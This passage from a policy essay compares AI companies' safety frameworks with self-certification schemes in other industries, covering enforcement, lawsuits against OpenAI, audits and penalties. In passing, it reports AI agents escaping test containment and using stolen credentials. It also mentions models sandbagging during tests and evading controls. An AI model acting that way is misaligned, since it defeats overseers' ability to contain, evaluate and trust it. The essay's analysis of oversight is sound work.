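The Commission could do little about a broken commitment until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over these models began. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. It can fine a company for breaching its duties or for giving misleading answers to a formal request. A hypothetical developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for one violation in California. The Commission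 can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but signing the code does not give the company immunity.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed escapes by their AI agents. By October the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models.

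The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall under this exemption, according to The Next Web's October account of the Commission's questions. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to describe tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it does not clearly cover agents that reached the real world by escaping. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model were already on sale, or if a signatory had failed to follow a framework it had promised to follow.

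### Lawsuits that quote the companies

California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, is the clearest attempt so far to hold a frontier developer to its safety statements. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and described robust monitoring and secure test environments. The state alleges that OpenAI actually failed to follow its own internal policies.

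These are claims about what a company was already doing, so they resemble the sentence about the weapons test more than the slogan or the promise of a report. To win on them, the state will need to show how OpenAI monitored its tests. The state complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

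The caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The older laws probably suit the state better because SB 53 provides for a capped fine, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law a court can also order a company to change its conduct, and penalties of $2,500 can add up if a judge counts each misled customer separately. In its *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, Bonta's office had told AI companies that this law applied to them.

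Only part of the suit depends on what OpenAI said. According to a post on the forum LessWrong (Vinyas 2026, *Vinyas's Shortform*), the claims include unfairly developing powerful models without adequate safeguards. The state also treats deception by the AI agents, such as their use of stolen credentials, as fraudulent conduct by OpenAI. If the court accepts these theories, a developer that never made a safety pledge could still be liable, which would give developers less reason to avoid making pledges.

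Florida had sued first, on 1 June 2026, accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Four of the complaint's ten counts allege deceptive or unfair practices, and another alleges fraudulent misrepresentation (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). The rest include negligence and product liability. Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and the return of profits (PPC Land, 2026).

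It also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Personal liability could deter executives in a way that a corporate fine does not. In the General Motors ignition case, by contrast, the company paid and prosecutors charged no employees.

Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under their states' consumer laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A coalition of attorneys general has also demanded information from OpenAI about a security incident and asserted that the company may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Sending such a letter takes few state resources and doesn't prove a violation, but it gives the company a reason to preserve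 its records and word its next public statement carefully.

OpenAI has a legal exposure that most of its competitors lack, because it began as a charity. MLex (2025) reported that in September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to make AI safe, and that they would enforce this. The next month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that his office had secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). A company can't change a concession to a regulator as easily as a page on its own website. But a duty to prioritise safety seems nearly as vague as the slogan in the invented example.

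Private plaintiffs have a harder time than states. Elon Musk sued OpenAI for taking his money and then abandoning its non-profit mission, but in 2026 a jury decided that he had waited too long (The Sacramento Bee, 2026). The verdict therefore settled little about whether a founding promise can bind an AI company. An ordinary customer who sues under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which is hard to show when the broken promise concerns a disaster that has not happened.

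Shareholders may be better placed to enforce a pledge. Investors who buy shares on the strength of a materially false statement can sue when the truth comes out and the price falls. Courts usually dismiss such claims over vague aspirations, but take specific statements about existing practices more seriously. Once Anthropic sells shares to the public, a false sentence in one of its risk reports could cost it far more than $1 million.

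## What the cases share and which weaknesses carry over to AI

In almost every scheme so far, a company made the declaration and someone else checked a small part of it, usually the part that was easiest to see. The table compares the main schemes with AI companies' safety pledges.

| Scheme | Who declares | Who checks | How often | Penalty for a first breach | Best compliance figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
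| Safe Harbor | Member company | Commerce, FTC | Paperwork yearly; one FTC case per 570 years of membership | Consent order, no fine | 31% of current members passed basic website tests (2008) |
| Privacy Shield | Member company | Commerce, FTC | 30 random checks a month among 5,000 members | Consent order, no fine | About 72% of spot checks found no problem (2019) |
| Data Privacy Framework | Member company | Commerce, FTC | Before listing, then occasional searches | Consent order, no fine | None |
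| TRUSTe seal | Website owner | TRUSTe, paid by the owner | Yearly, with over 1,000 reviews skipped | Loss of the seal | 94.6% of sealed sites trustworthy, against 97.5% of others |
| COPPA programmes | App or website owner | A programme paid by the owner | Yearly | Discipline by the programme; FTC fine possible | 90% of certified apps sent no location or contact data without consent, against about 95% of all children's apps (2018) |
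| Energy Star to 2010 | Manufacturer | Mainly rivals | No schedule | Loss of the label | 87–90% of models met the standard (2010) |
| Energy Star from 2011 | Manufacturer | Laboratory and certifier, paid by the manufacturer | Before sale, then at least 10% of models a year in many categories | Loss of the label, public naming | 94% (2023) |
| CE marking | Manufacturer | National authorities | Targeted, no fixed rate | Set by national law | About 82% of suspect goods free of banned substances (2023) |
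| Food ingredients (GRAS) | Ingredient maker | Experts it chooses; FDA if told | Never, if undisclosed | Halt to sales | None |
| US cars | Carmaker | NHTSA | 118 vehicle tests in a year | Recall, and up to $27,900 per violation | At least six in seven tests led to no recall (2025) |
| Boeing's delegated staff | Boeing employees, for the FAA | FAA | Ongoing, with one FAA employee per 32 delegates | Fine or loss of authority | 63% of production audits passed (2024) |
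| White House AI pledge, 2023 | Developer | Nobody official | No schedule | None under the pledge | 53% of promises documented (2024) |
| AI frameworks under SB 53 | Developer | State attorney general | No schedule | Up to $1 million | None |

The last column is not a sound basis for ranking the schemes. The Boeing and CE figures come from places where inspectors expected problems, and the 53 per cent figure covers only what AI companies published, which is what Wang and colleagues set out to measure. Energy Star has the best figure among the schemes with regular outside testing, but electricity use is the easiest thing in the table to measure, so the table alone doesn't show how much the testing helped. Studies that follow many companies under different conditions are better evidence of the effect of testing.

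### Responsible Care and the missing sanctions

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and in 1989 the main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. The programme also let members set their own targets. A member had to reduce its waste, for instance, but decided by how much, much as an AI developer sets its own danger thresholds.

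King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that American plants must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and then compared each plant with others like it:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and sector

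They put the result on a standardised scale and averaged it across each company's plants. From 1990, members improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members (standard error 0.014). This gap is small, since a typical company's score moved by about 0.4 points from year to year. The difference is clearer in total emissions, where non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began and members' rose by only about 2. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were also more likely to be members, and Edelman later found the same pattern among websites with TRUSTe seals.

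The finding that members did worse is fragile. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully than others did. The results still support the more modest conclusion that the programme did not make its members improve faster.

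The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. If a lack of checking had caused the problem, this should have fixed it. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they give reason to doubt that outside certification changes conduct by itself. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes also discipline their members, through pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

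Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to police themselves. Plants that had committed were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to comply but cannot replace enforcement that deters. Since plants chose whether to commit, some of these differences may reflect the kind of plant that volunteered.

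The two studies can be reconciled. A threat made when companies join may attract those that only want protection, while regular inspection afterwards keeps the sincere ones to their commitments.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay the checker comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules already limited an auditor to three years in a row with the same plant and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest one at a textile plant cost about 40,000.

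Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants over two years. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers remeasured a random fifth of the readings without warning.
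- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the readings that the researchers rechecked were false reports of compliance, many of them just below the legal limit. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, so it is hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest individuals. The reformed plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones.

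The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without the rechecks, or the rechecks without the higher fee. They also warned that the results might not apply to other industries. Gujarat's regulator did punish plants with very high readings, sometimes by cutting off their electricity. Truthful reports therefore had consequences, which matters especially for AI. 3ie, which funds such evaluations, reported that the regulator was changing its rules in response to the findings.

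### Lapses that nobody notices

AI companies have let their promises lapse, but so far someone has usually noticed. Outsiders complained about xAI's late framework and Google's late model card, whereas Connolly had to search the whole Safe Harbor list to find similar lapses. At least eight signatories of the Seoul pledge still had no published framework in March 2025. They are a closer match than xAI or Google to the lapsed members Connolly found, because no public register marked them as late.

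Changes to the wording are easier to miss. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) could compare versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks because both companies revised them while the researchers were scoring them. In February 2025 xAI promised that outside teams would test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might show such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Some revisions came with no change log or explanation, so readers could not easily tell whether a company was correcting its framework or weakening its commitments.

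The evidence therefore shows lapses in AI, but the unnoticed lapses it documents are mainly in the details. The most worrying one involved a protection rather than a company's status. Anthropic itself took eleven months to notice the gap in its filters. A register like New York's will help people notice a missing document, but it would not have helped them find that gap.

### Paperwork before conduct

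The FTC brought 36 of its 39 Safe Harbor cases over false certification and only three over violations of the privacy principles. AI enforcement shows no such pattern yet. Official action in 2026 has focused more on conduct, since California's suit against OpenAI and the FTC's demands for documents both concern incidents in which AI agents did something harmful or unauthorised.

Fame may explain part of the difference, because the leading AI developers are at least as well known as the three companies in those Safe Harbor cases. A regulator can identify OpenAI as a target without a list. Smaller developers could still be protected by their obscurity, as most Safe Harbor members were.

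Outside researchers, however, do mostly measure paperwork. Stelling and colleagues gave 12 companies a total of 780 scores for what their frameworks promised, and they warn that a company may do more or less than it has written down. If California's attorney general starts bringing cases under SB 53, the easiest to bring will be ones like the Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers. There is no evidence yet that AI regulators prefer such cases, but they have the same incentive that led regulators elsewhere to prefer them.

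### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Each of the six developers in the White House accord will choose its own auditor. This is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but weaker in one respect, because the Indian auditors had to file their reports with a regulator.

The evidence suggests that this weakness carries over to AI, but it doesn't establish that AI audits are already biased. Very few such audits exist, and METR has published disagreements with Anthropic that an auditor beholden to the company would probably have softened.

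A company can also make a favorable audit more likely by narrowing its scope. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had promised an outside review roughly every year, which was more than most developers offered, but had limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such an auditor could confirm that staff had held every required meeting without checking whether the safeguards worked. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, so an outside auditor would often have no independent internal review to build on.

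*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a proper auditing profession, calls for standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. The Gujarat package offers one, and parts of it would transfer well to AI. For example, six developers could start paying into a common fund immediately. But random assignment means less when only a handful of organisations can do the work, and a surprise recheck would require a second team with deep access to confidential systems.

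### Judgments the company makes in private

This weakness carries over most clearly because AI developers, like food companies, make the crucial safety judgments themselves. They sometimes even decide whether a rule applies at all, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

The frameworks leave much room for such judgments. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurement attached. Most companies also use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and often do not make clear who has the final say. OpenAI has an unusually well-defined safety advisory group, but the company's leaders can decide without it.

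Several developers measure risk against what competitors have already released. If each of them does this, every release makes the next one easier to justify, and standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

This discretion has a decent defence, because nobody knows exactly which abilities the next model will have, and a rigid rule written two years ago might now forbid something harmless or permit something dangerous. AI developers are also more open than the food companies that disclose nothing, because their frameworks are public and several publish test results. But publication only lets outsiders see the companies' judgments. METR needed privileged access to establish that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold when the company had judged otherwise.

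### Small penalties for a first breach

Under American law, AI companies also face weak penalties, or none, for a first breach. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework, so even SB 53's capped fine is uncertain.

Under European law, by contrast, the invented developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If breaking a rule would earn it €20 million, the expected fine would exceed the gain once the chance of being caught and fined passed about 3.3 per cent. This assumes the maximum fine, and the European Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers.

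American law plainly sets weak penalties, but their effect on AI developers is unproven. No developer has yet paid a fine for breaking a safety framework, and none has changed course after facing one. The record elsewhere suggests that the size of a fine matters less when nobody checks compliance. Responsible Care had neither real sanctions nor outside checks at first, and adding certifiers alone produced no measurable improvement. In Gujarat, truthful reports and a regulator willing to act on them worked together.

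### Few developers, closely watched

Safe Harbor had thousands of members, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. This mostly makes the AI pledges easier to check. Journalists can follow every major release, former employees can quickly find a reporter, and a regulator could examine every leading developer each year instead of a sample.

The American nuclear industry offers a hopeful precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and it could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when a member resisted. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

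But regulation had also reduced economic competition between those power companies, which made it easier to share lessons and slow down. AI developers are racing one another, and they have no equivalent yet of a commission that can close a plant. Small numbers have another drawback, since everybody knows everybody in an industry with six leading companies and a few qualified auditors.

### Standards that companies write themselves

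AI developers can rewrite their own frameworks, which weakens their pledges. A developer could have a perfect compliance record while lowering its standards, so the compliance figures in the table make AI developers look better than they would under a fixed rule.

The freedom to revise has some value in a young field, where companies are learning which tests are useless and can copy one another's better ideas. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer would score 54 per cent if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every point, three times the median of 18 per cent. Some companies have therefore already promised to do much of what others leave out, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't fully explain the low scores.

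### Tests that are still immature

A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's energy use twice and get nearly the same answer, but no test can yet establish with similar confidence that an AI model could not help someone make a biological weapon. A developer may therefore run every test it promised and still be wrong about what its model can do, and a regulator will struggle to prove that a poor test was dishonest. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, for example by hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test, whereas an AI model might do something similar without anyone at the company intending it.

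This difference limits what AI can borrow from other industries more in some areas than in others. The best practices that Stelling and colleagues found would score 75 per cent on governance, which includes risk officers and board committees, but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. Their explanation is that banks, airlines and nuclear plants worked out governance practices long ago, whereas some practices for analysing and evaluating risk may not exist anywhere. A developer therefore has less excuse for lacking an internal auditor than for lacking a reliable test for loss of control.

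Brundage and colleagues find a similar limit on what auditors can do. They propose four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline, and recommend that the leading developers reach the second soon.

### Harms that nobody can recall

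Cars, bulbs and food became safer partly because people studied failures and withdrew bad products. That may not work for the worst AI risks. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve weights that others have downloaded or undo an epidemic that a model helped to start. This is a strong reason not to rely on self-certification followed by penalties, because the penalty may come after a single breach has already done irreversible harm.

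It also makes a clean safety record less informative. Years without an incident would be good evidence against a common, minor fault, but weak evidence against a rare, catastrophic one. The 737 MAX had flown for more than a year before its first crash.

### How far to trust the comparison

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for learning from other industries. They argue that AI gets less outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food, and that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record elsewhere. They conclude from Boeing's case that an overseer without its own experts becomes a rubber stamp. They also say that the older schemes are not gold standards and do not solve AI's distinctive problems. Several of the authors work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the demand for audits.

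Their account of CE marking is more favourable than the evidence supports. It describes retailers, insurers and inspectors as all having reason to keep bad products off the market. That is fairly accurate for an established shop, but much less so for an online marketplace where a seller can close its account and disappear. The leading AI developers resemble the shop. Someone who downloads an open model and removes its safeguards is more like the seller who disappears, and the original developer's pledge may do little to restrain that person.

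The strongest published argument against the comparison is that older industries learned by trial and error. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI may not allow this, because abilities can appear suddenly, some harms could be irreversible, models might evade controls, and competition rewards speed. This is a reason not to copy the old methods, but their failures are still relevant. If declarations with light checks worked poorly for privacy policies, where mistakes were usually correctable, they are unlikely to work better for AI, where some mistakes may not be.

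Another objection is that safety frameworks were never meant to be certificates. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account. On that view, vague wording is to be expected in a working document, and comparing it with a CE declaration is somewhat unfair. The argument was stronger in 2023, before California and the EU gave frameworks legal weight. Developers also cite their frameworks when they ask the public for trust.
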